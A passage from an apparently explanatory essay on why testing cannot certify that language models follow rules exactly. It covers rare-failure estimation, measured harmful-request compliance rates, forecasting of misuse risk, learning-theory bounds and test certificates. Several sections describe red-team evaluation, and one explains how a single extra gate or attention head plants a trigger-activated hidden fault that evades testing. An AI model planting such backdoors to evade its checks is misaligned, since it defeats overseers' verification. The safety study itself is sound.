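Kaur also concludes that when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is easy to misread, because both results can favour the acceptable rate. If the elevated rate is 1%, for example, about five failures are expected, so a run with one failure favours the acceptable rate, though less strongly than a clean run does.

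Kaur caps the number of tests at 100,000 and finds that a run without failures cannot shift the odds by a factor of two if the elevated rate $p$ is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This threshold assumes that the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. If the alternative is instead a model that never fails, half as many tests are needed, and 100,000 are enough to shift the odds by a factor of two when $p$ is one in 100,000. The number of tests needed still grows in proportion to $1/p$.

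These figures apply to a fixed list of prompts. A skilled attack can provide far more evidence than one prompt if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine, the same shift as from about 4,400 prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the factor would be only 1.5. Estimating these percentages requires trying the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report such results.

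### Ultra-high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines this problem for systems such as aircraft controls, where the required probability of failure can be as low as $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. A design fault is always present in the program but causes failures only on some inputs, so failures in use look random. A system that just meets the requirement fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. Waiting for a single failure would take on average about 1.14 million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

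Butler and Finelli then asked whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the progress of debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Redundancy, in which several separately written programs vote, doesn't solve the problem either, because a calculated rate of $10^{-9}$ depends on the programs failing independently, and showing this by experiment takes as much testing as before.

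The argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs in use and can be tested quickly. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need 1.32 years of testing. Language models are often closer to this case than flight controls are, since a developer can run many copies at once, but somebody still has to grade the answers.

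*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that critical software often needs to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels that have a scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges the difficulty, although it recommends probabilistic testing.

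One reply is that testers rarely start from ignorance. They may know that a design is simple, or that similar systems have worked for years. Suppose a system either never fails or fails at least once in a million inputs, and the tester wants to be 95% sure that it never fails. If the tester initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, this takes at most about 2.9 million tests without a failure. If evidence about the design already makes the tester 90% sure, 750,000 are enough. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing systems from the start so that their reliability doesn't depend on quantities that nobody can measure.

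At $10^{-9}$, however, confidence depends almost entirely on the prior evidence. If a system is either perfect or fails once in a billion inputs, three million clean tests raise the tester's confidence that it is perfect from 90% to only 90.03%. The design evidence is more useful if it shows that any remaining fault would cause frequent failures. If every possible fault affects at least one input in a thousand, about 3,000 clean tests raise confidence from 50% to at least 95%. This is hard to show for a neural network, whose faults can be as rare as the comparison model's.

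### Estimating rates too low to sample

Researchers have developed ways to estimate a failure rate with far fewer tests than direct sampling needs. The main one is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then weights each failure by how much rarer its input is under the original distribution $p$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right].$$

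If the second number copies the first in half of the pairs used to test the faulty comparison model, about 500 of 1,000 tests fail. Each failure has a weight of about $2^{-31}$, so the estimate is close to the true rate of $2^{-32}$. A tester who doesn't think to try equal pairs will almost certainly see no failures and get an estimate of zero. The method measures how often a known kind of failure occurs, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that the model never fails.

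In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or part of a word) the most likely output of small transformers with one, two and four layers. They measured the true rates with 4.3 billion samples and found them to be between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Two forms of importance sampling did best. A third method, which doesn't need to find a failing input, split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It was less accurate but still beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton think methods like the third could be useful when failing inputs are practically impossible to find, such as when a model computes a cryptographic hash.

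Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a very rare event into a chain of more likely stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. It was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but recombination scored best when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

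The randomness in these experiments came from the inputs, but a model that samples its text can also fail rarely on a single fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% of them at least once when it sampled 10,000 answers to each. The researchers also altered the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then reweighted the results to estimate the original rates. These estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

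For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated failure rate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 direct samples, but the contrast suggests that a rate measured for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

Importance sampling can also go wrong when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models trained to write more secure code. They reversed and exaggerated the effect of that training until insecure code became common, measured how quickly the failure rate changed, and extrapolated back to the original model. With about 1,000 graded answers per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct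 counts, at rates down to nearly one in 100,000. In one case, where the altered model never produced the original's failing programs, importance sampling gave about a hundredth of the true rate, while extrapolation was 31% too high. Extrapolation was also inaccurate in some cases, including one estimate about eight times too low. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and shift effort towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

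### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each query they find the probability $p$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls roughly along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score $\psi_n$ that one query in $n$ exceeds then satisfies

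$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the score. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has about one in 4,300. The line then predicts 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 4.6% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful answer. Angell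 and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer, and forecast the highest risk among unseen paraphrases from 30% of a set of 7,725.

Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that risk rises gradually towards the worst queries, so that the highest scores in a small sample indicate what lies beyond them. The second assumption does not hold for the faulty comparison model, which fails on every equal pair and no others. The ten highest scores in a random sample would almost certainly all come from unequal pairs, so they would not reveal the fault.

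## Why can a highly accurate model have learned the wrong rule?

The comparison model's fault is hard to find by random testing, and a model trained on random examples can easily acquire it. If the training data never include two equal numbers, they contain no evidence about the right answer for such pairs. György and colleagues base their argument against purely statistical learning on cases like this. Such learning aims for low average error on the training distribution. They argue that it gives no reason to expect an exact rule, even if the rule is simple and every valid input had some chance of appearing in training.

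### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose that a learner receives $n$ random inputs with their correct answers and has to name the rule behind the answers. There are two candidates, $h$ and $h'$, which disagree on a random input with probability $p$. With probability $(1-p)^n$, all $n$ inputs fall where the candidates agree. Both candidates then produce exactly the same examples, so the learner responds in the same way whichever of them is true. It cannot name both, so it fails for at least one. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least $(1-p)^n$, and the larger one is at least half of that:

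$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^n \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1-np) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4} \quad\text{if}\quad n \le \frac{1}{2p}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the two candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart disagree on a random example. György and colleagues' main theorem is that, with fewer than $1/(2p)$ random examples, every learner has at least a one-in-four chance of naming the wrong rule for at least one choice of the true rule.

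The rules "at least as large" and "strictly larger" disagree on a random pair of 32-bit numbers with probability $p = 2^{-32}$, so the threshold is about 2.1 billion random pairs. More generally, if the two numbers have $d$ binary digits in total, the rules disagree with probability $2^{-d/2}$ and a learner needs on the order of $2^{d/2}$ examples, so making each number one digit longer doubles the number of examples needed.

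Nothing else about the task looks difficult. "Yes" and "no" are each correct about half the time. Both rules are also linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the binary digits of the two numbers, the rules answer "yes" when

$$\sum_i 2^i (a_i - b_i) \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i 2^i (a_i - b_i) \ge 1$$

respectively, so they differ only in the threshold.

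György and colleagues contrast how quickly a learner can reduce its average error with how long it can take to find the exact rule. For any linear rule on $d$ binary digits, a number of examples that grows roughly like $d^2$ is enough to bring the average error below $1/d$. But suppose the true rule is either "always no" or "yes only if every digit is 0". Finding out which takes on the order of $2^d$ uniformly random examples, nearly as many as there are inputs. The uniform distribution covers the whole input space, although developers often blame such failures on training data that do not.

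The theorem is close to the best possible result of its kind. Each wrong rule fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. If there are $k$ wrong rules, then by the union bound, about $\ln(20k)/p$ examples are enough to eliminate all of them with 95% confidence. For the two comparison rules, this is about 13 billion random pairs.

Researchers often say that such a model has learned a statistical shortcut. György and colleagues define a learner as having picked up a shortcut if its worst-case error is no better than that of random guessing. A deterministic model that gives even one wrong answer has a worst-case error of 1, so by this definition every inexact deterministic model has learned a shortcut, however rarely it errs. On the comparison task, a learner given too few random examples cannot avoid the risk of learning a shortcut.

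### Learners that have no preference

By the theorem, every learner must do badly on one of the two rules, but a developer only cares about the rule that matters in practice. A learner that always names "at least as large", whatever the data, is never wrong when that is the true rule.

György and colleagues partly close this gap with a second theorem about symmetric learners. A learner has label symmetry if exchanging "yes" and "no" throughout the training data exchanges them in its predictions. It has variable symmetry if reordering the input positions, in the same way in training and in use, makes no difference to its predictions. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, have variable symmetry under ordinary gradient training. They also have label symmetry if the random starting weights of the last layer are as likely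 to be positive as negative.

Swapping the two numbers in every training example and flipping every answer turns examples of "at least as large" into examples of "strictly larger", and uniformly random pairs stay uniformly random. By symmetry, such a network learns each rule from its own random examples with the same probability. The first theorem guarantees that the network fails to learn one of the rules with probability at least one in four, so it fails to learn each with at least that probability. With fewer than 2.1 billion examples, it therefore cannot reliably learn even the one rule that the developer wants.

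Transformers treat different positions differently, so they do not have variable symmetry. But nothing in the design of an untrained transformer distinguishes the symbol 0 from the symbol 1. Exchanging the two symbols turns each 32-bit number $x$ into $4{,}294{,}967{,}295 - x$, which reverses the order of any two numbers. Flipping the answers too again turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger", so the same bound applies.

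Symmetry in this sense means having no preference, so the data must rule out every alternative. György and colleagues see a dilemma for language models, because natural language is so varied that a learner must be very general to handle it, but exact learning gets harder as the learner becomes more general.

### What gradient descent finds

Even when the data determine the rule, training may not find it. Language models are trained by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This probability is always below 1, so the loss stays positive and gradient descent keeps changing the parameters even when every answer is right.

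If some linear rule fits all the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy trains a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. György and colleagues show two ways this can go wrong on the comparison task.

A highly accurate model can have learned the wrong rule partly because training can converge extremely slowly. A linear classifier trained on a small dataset, for which the maximum-margin classifier is exactly right, took so long to reach the exact weights that the time had to be plotted on an exponential scale. Comparing numbers also requires very precise weights. To compare every pair of 32-bit numbers correctly, a linear classifier has to give the highest digit more than a billion times the weight of the lowest.

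The maximum-margin classifier may also be the wrong rule. In a second experiment, György and colleagues drew training examples at random from those nearest to the true boundary, which should be the most informative. The number of examples needed to make the maximum-margin classifier exact still grew exponentially with the length of the numbers. They also cite a 2023 case in which Guy Van den Broeck set a transformer's weights so that it solved a logic problem exactly. Further training on correct examples of that problem could destroy the exact solution. A loss that only counts mistakes would have left the weights unchanged, but gradient descent cannot easily minimise such a loss.

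Training can fail to find a rule even when the data determine it, as parity rules show. Under a parity rule, the output is "yes" if a hidden subset of the input digits contains an odd number of 1s. Any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so random examples quickly distinguish them. With 100 binary digits there are $2^{100}$ parity rules, but 105 random examples rule out all but the true one with about 97% probability. But gradient descent averages over a batch of examples at each step, and this average is almost the same whichever subset is correct. Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLM-ERM* that a simplified form of gradient descent, which updates one parameter at a time on fresh examples, needs a number of steps that grows like $2^n$ for $n$ digits at a fixed batch size.

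Singhal and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 examples of a parity rule with ten hidden digits. The models fitted the training data but were no better than chance on new inputs. Fine-tuning models already trained on large amounts of text did not solve such tasks either. The researchers then asked a language model to propose short programs from the examples, and kept the program with the fewest errors on held-out examples. With only 200 labelled examples, this method typically recovered the exact rule, including for parity and for testing whether a number is prime. It was accurate but not always exact at recognising palindromes and correctly nested brackets, and no better than chance at predicting the parity of a cryptographic hash.

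The failure on parity therefore comes from the search method, and a different learner can succeed with far fewer examples. But the first theorem still applies to a learner that proposes programs. After 200 random pairs of 32-bit numbers, "at least as large" and "strictly larger" almost certainly both fit every pair, so choosing between them is a guess.

### Teaching with chosen examples

The theorems assume that the training inputs are random. A teacher who knows the rule can choose them instead, and far fewer examples may then be enough. György and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier on a finite set of inputs with $d$ coordinates, a maximum-margin learner can recover the rule exactly from a suitably chosen set of at most $2d+2$ examples. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, $d$ is 64, so 130 well-chosen examples are enough.

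Suppose the learner is trained on every possible input. The maximum-margin classifier is then correct on all of them. Its weights are a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of differences between "yes" examples and "no" examples that lie as close to the boundary as possible. There may be a huge number of these differences, but Carathéodory's theorem implies that $d+1$ of them are always enough to build the same weights. Each difference involves two examples, so $2d+2$ examples are enough.

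A teaching set is specific to its learner. György and colleagues expect that a multilayer perceptron would do very badly with the same 130 examples, because it can represent many other rules that also fit them. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and finding one for a powerful model may be infeasible. The teacher also has to know the correct rule already, which is realistic for arithmetic or a refund policy but less so for many other things that a language model learns.

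Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* that gradient descent can also teach a neural network exact binary addition from chosen examples, with high probability. Adding two 10-bit numbers requires 40 training examples, although there are more than a million possible pairs. Each example shows one local step on its own, such as what to do when both numbers have a 1 in the same position. The researchers encode the steps so that learning one does not interfere with learning another. The trained network then runs in a loop, taking its own rounded output as its next input, until it has processed every carry.

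The proof also covers multiplication and a simple instruction that can run any computer program when repeated. But it applies to the average of many two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, and the encoding already contains much of the algorithm's structure. It shows that gradient descent can learn an exact rule in this setting, but not that ordinary training of a language model will do so.

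### Teaching the steps of a logic puzzle

In their logic experiment, György and colleagues test a more practical way to help a learner, showing it how to reach the answer. If a puzzle's facts include "frail" and a rule states that anyone frail is grumpy, then "grumpy" follows. The standard procedure, forward chaining, repeatedly adds every conclusion whose conditions are already known until it has proved the statement in question or nothing new follows.

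In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated the puzzles in two ways. In the "rule-priority" method, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true. In the "label-priority" method, they first decided at random which statements were true and then drew facts and rules consistent with those decisions. A model that reasons correctly should do equally well on both. They trained BERT, an earlier type of transformer, to answer directly. It became nearly perfect on puzzles from the method used in training, but this ability did not carry over to the other method, whichever one it was trained on.

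A randomly generated puzzle with more rules tends to have more provable statements, so a model could use the number of rules as a shortcut for guessing whether a statement is provable. Generating the puzzles differently can change how well this shortcut works, but it does not change what makes a statement provable.

György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on rule-priority puzzles, with and without written reasoning. In the version with reasoning, the training text spelled out each step of forward chaining before the answer. This version reached accuracies of 1.0 on rule-priority puzzles and 0.999 on label-priority ones, while the version trained on answers alone did far worse. With the steps written out, the model only had to learn a single step of deduction and apply it repeatedly, instead of carrying out several steps at once.

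The model still made mistakes on label-priority puzzles, and it may also make some on rule-priority ones. The researchers tested on 2,048 generated puzzles, and by the rule of three, making no errors on that many is compatible with an error rate of 0.15%. The puzzles needed at most six steps of deduction, so the result doesn't show how the model performs on longer chains.

### Equal test loss, different behaviour

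More random data would eventually separate the two comparison rules, because equal pairs turn up at a rate of one in 4.3 billion. Other inputs have zero probability under the training distribution, so even infinite data could not separate rules that differ only on those inputs. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for language models.

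One study trained small transformers on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every such string obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training or in the usual test data. A model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's to match the totals. The test loss does not depend on whether it does this, because the loss is computed only on strings that obey both rules.

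With ordinary training, the models obeyed the first rule on 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs. Two further versions received additional training data, which encouraged the rule in one and discouraged it in the other. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they obeyed the rule, so it was impossible to tell from the test loss which behaviour a model had learned. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable when even unlimited data of the available kind cannot determine it.

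The problem remains even if the unusual prompts have a tiny positive probability. For one theoretical type of training data, Reizinger and colleagues prove that two models can have arbitrarily close test losses even though only one of them can learn a new task from examples in a long prompt. Such prompts are so rare that the missing ability hardly affects the average loss.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

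Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the same kind of gap in a model of planetary motion. They simulated planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were excellent, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

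They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The predicted forces were poor. The researchers also used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to describe the predictions on five samples of solar systems. It produced a different formula each time, and none resembled Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. Symbolic regression did find the correct law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the poor force predictions, since symbolic regression could also produce them from predictions that are merely inaccurate.

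Vafa and colleagues took models that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. The models seemed to keep track of just enough of the position to predict the next move.

A follow-up shows that the orbit result depends heavily on the training set-up. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how the original model represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, with no initial information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. They replaced the symbols with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model received as input, and tested how well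 a linear formula could recover physical quantities from its internal activations.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for gravitational force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two positions, the model represented Newton's forces almost perfectly. Given 100, it instead represented the ellipse that the planet follows, as in Kepler's older description, and its predictions were more accurate. The two results are compatible because this test measures what a model represents internally, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured how a model adapts to a new task. But the follow-up shows that transformers can learn Newton's law from orbits.

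Calling the ellipse "the wrong rule" also needs a qualification. Both simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse. On the training distribution, continuing the ellipse and calculating the force therefore gave different answers with probability zero. The difference between the two rules would matter only on a new task, such as predicting forces or the motion of two heavy planets that disturb each other.

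### Does training have to fail?

None of these results shows that every training process must end with the wrong rule. The first theorem of György and colleagues assumes random examples and a target that could be any rule in the class. The second drops the arbitrary target but requires both the learner and the input distribution to be symmetric. Changing any of these assumptions can change the conclusion. For example, if the two numbers are equal in half of the training pairs, five random examples distinguish "at least as large" from "strictly larger" with about 97% probability.

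A foundation model pretrained on a large body of text is not a symmetric learner on the comparison task. The symbols 0 and 1 play very different roles in that text, and people write about equal amounts far more often than a uniform distribution would generate them. A user can also state the rule in words. The model then has to apply the rule rather than infer it from input-output pairs, and the lower bounds do not cover that problem.

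Training can also favour the general rule when the data leave the choice open. The models of Reizinger and colleagues obeyed the equal-numbers rule on 43.7% of the unusual prompts although the loss did not reward this, whereas untrained models never did. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) likewise found that gradient training repeatedly favoured general rules for arithmetic over faulty ones that fitted the same data. Such a preference, called an inductive bias, comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training method, and it helps only if the preferred rule is the right one.

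György and colleagues accept that current methods might eventually learn exact rules, because the training data could gradually become a teaching set as developers add data for each new weakness. They doubt this will happen because people have kept finding new failures of the same kind after each round of repairs. This doubt rests on their interpretation of the record up to mid-2025, not on the theorems.

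## Can input–output tests certify a rule?

Testing can certify a rule if the set of valid inputs is small enough to test in full. Suppose the comparison model handles only 8-bit numbers, from 0 to 255. A deterministic model that answers correctly on all 65,536 pairs follows the rule exactly. At a billion tests a second, testing every pair takes about four seconds for 16-bit numbers (4.3 billion pairs) and 585 years for 32-bit numbers. The tester needs a trusted source of correct answers, which for this task can be a one-line program. The model also has to stay the same afterwards, since retraining it or changing its prompt may change the function it computes.

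Most rules that people want language models to follow have too many possible inputs to test them all. Even if every refund request consisted of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be $10^{60}$ possible requests. Whether testing a tiny fraction of the inputs is enough to certify a rule depends on which other functions the model might be computing.

### Certificates

The certificates of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, mentioned earlier, make this dependence precise. For a finite set $X$ of inputs, a hypothesis class $H$ and a target function $f^*$ in $H$, a set $S$ of tests is a certificate if every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

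$$h(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; h(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in X.$$

The certificate size is the number of tests in the smallest certificate. It never exceeds the number of inputs, because the full set of inputs is always a certificate. The tester runs only one model, and passing the tests proves that model correct only if its function is in $H$.

A few tests can be enough to certify a rule, even when it belongs to a large class of functions. Suppose the tester knows that the model answers "yes" exactly when $a - b \ge c$, for some unknown whole number $c$. With 32-bit numbers, there are about 8.6 billion such functions, but two tests can certify the correct rule, $a \ge b$. A "yes" for (7, 7) shows that $c$ is at most 0, and a "no" for (7, 8) shows that $c$ is greater than −1, so $c$ must be 0.

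A smaller class can be much harder. Let both numbers run from 0 to 3, and suppose that the model either follows the correct rule or has exactly one of four faults, each affecting a single value of $a$:

| Fault | Pairs $(a, b)$ that the model gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" when $a = 0$ | (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) |
| Always "yes" when $a = 1$ | (1, 2), (1, 3) |
| Always "no" when $a = 2$ | (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) |
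| Always "no" when $a = 3$ | (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3) |

No pair appears in two rows, so a single test can expose at most one of the faults. After any three tests, at least one faulty model has answered everything correctly, and the tester cannot tell it from the correct one. Four tests are enough, for example (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 0) and (3, 0).

By the same reasoning, if any class contains $N$ wrong functions whose sets of errors do not overlap, every certificate for that class has at least $N$ tests. For 32-bit numbers, one such fault for each value of $a$ gives $2^{32}$ faulty models, so a certificate needs at least $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, tests. This class has only half as many functions as the one that two tests could certify, but it is harder to certify because its faults have no errors in common.

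### One extra gate

Classes like this arise from very small changes to a model's design. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis first show this for threshold circuits. Each gate takes binary digits or the outputs of earlier gates as inputs, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

Suppose a circuit with $s$ gates computes a function of $n$ binary digits, and the hypothesis class contains all circuits with at most $s+1$ gates and depth at most $d$, where $d \ge 2$ is fixed and at least the depth of the original circuit. The theorem implies that every certificate for the function then needs at least $2^n$ tests, so it must include every possible input.

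To prove this, they use the additional gate to detect one particular input. For the input 101, the gate can check whether

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \ge 2,$$

which is true only if the three digits are 1, 0 and 1. The gate's output then goes to the circuit's final gate, with a weight so large that it overrides everything else. The new circuit gives the wrong answer on 101 and agrees with the original everywhere else. A similar circuit exists for each of the $2^n$ inputs, and no two of them share an error.

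A single gate can compare two 32-bit numbers, as the earlier formula for linear classifiers shows. But if the model might be a circuit with two gates, certifying that it follows the comparison rule requires testing all $2^{64}$ pairs.

The difficulty need not come from the function itself. Consider the rule that accepts a string of binary digits if it contains exactly one 1 or consists entirely of 1s. Computing it takes two threshold gates. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that, among all circuits with at most two gates and a depth of two, the smallest certificate has

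$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + 2n + 2$$

tests. For strings of 20 digits, that is 232. If the class also allows a third gate, the number jumps to 1,048,576.

### One extra attention head

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for an idealised Transformer with limited numerical precision. An attention head combines information from different positions in the input, and in this idealised version each head averages over only the positions with the highest score. If one head is added to the last layer and six numbers are added to the representation of each position, the complete list of inputs is again the only certificate for every function that the original design could compute.

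The extra head detects a chosen trigger string. It scores each position 2 if the input differs from the trigger there and 1 if it matches. If any position differs, the head therefore attends only to the differing positions, which all carry the value 0. If the whole input matches, it attends to the matching positions, which carry the value 1, and this value overrides the model's answer.

### Tolerating a few errors

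If a tester accepts a model that is almost exact, the number of tests needed depends on how the tester states the tolerance. If the model may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, such as 1%, the number of tests in the smallest certificate grows at most with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, divided by that fraction. This is manageable for the circuits and Transformers above. But 1% of all pairs of 32-bit numbers is about 180 quadrillion pairs, so the "strictly larger" model, with 4.3 billion errors, easily meets this standard.

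If the tester instead permits a fixed number of errors, certification stays nearly as hard as before. If the trigger fixes only $t$ of the $n$ digits, it covers a block of $2^{n-t}$ inputs, and there are $2^t$ such blocks. A faulty model can be wrong on at least half of a block, so if the tester permits fewer than $2^{n-t-1}$ errors, the certificate must include a test from every block. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, permitting 1,000 errors still requires at least $2^{53}$ tests, about nine quadrillion.

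### Errors in trained models

The faults in the proofs are constructed deliberately, but Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also studied errors that remain after training. They trained Transformers with about 205,000 parameters to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. During training, the models also learned to predict the digits of the correct sum and the carries. The researchers accepted a model only if it made no errors on two fixed sets of up to 20,000 number pairs each, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. They tested each pair with the correct sum and with every wrong sum that differed from it in one digit.

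They collected 150 accepted models at each of three sizes, and tested them in the same way on a quarter of all pairs, which they had held out:

| Length of each number | Held-out tests | Faulty models out of 150 | Median errors per faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The typical faulty 12-bit model was wrong on about one test in 3.8 million. Some of the rise in faulty models probably comes from the larger test sets, which give rare errors more chances to appear.

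At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models shared an error, so exposing them all takes a minimum of ten tests, one per model. At 12 bits, 40 tests expose all 44 faulty models. But the researchers could choose these tests only because they already knew where the errors were. A tester who samples the 10-bit test set at random without repeats needs 3,010,601 tests, nearly 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten models. The number is so high because one model makes only a single error, which a random sample of half the tests would miss half the time.

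Testing only the inputs where failures are likely helps somewhat. The researchers sampled only correct sums and sums with an error in one of the three highest digits. At 10 bits, this subset is a third of the test set but contains 65 of the 72 distinct inputs on which at least one model failed. At 12 bits, however, one faulty model makes no errors in the subset.

The models without held-out errors may not be exact either. The 12-bit test set contains only correct and nearly correct sums, while there are about 137 billion possible inputs. (At 8 bits there are only 33.5 million, few enough to test completely.)

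The theorems cover every function that the enlarged design can compute, but training may produce only a small share of those functions. The experiment shows that trained models can have rare errors in different places, though it does not show that certifying trained models takes exponentially many tests. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier. Such biases would offer little protection against somebody who plants a hidden fault, since the extra gate is a simple way to create one.

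A tester can use a restriction on the class only if they know what the restriction is. For some kinds of machine, a limit on size is enough.

### Machines with a limited number of states

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. It can test whether $a \ge b$ by reading the binary digits of the two numbers in pairs, starting with the most significant. This takes three states: "equal so far", "$a$ is larger" and "$b$ is larger". The automaton starts in "equal so far", moves to one of the other two at the first pair of digits that differ, and stays there. It outputs "yes" if it finishes in "equal so far" or "$a$ is larger".

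In the 1970s, Chow and Vasilevskii independently found a way to certify such machines, now known as the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the tests as all strings of the form

$$C \cdot \Sigma^{\le k+1} \cdot W.$$

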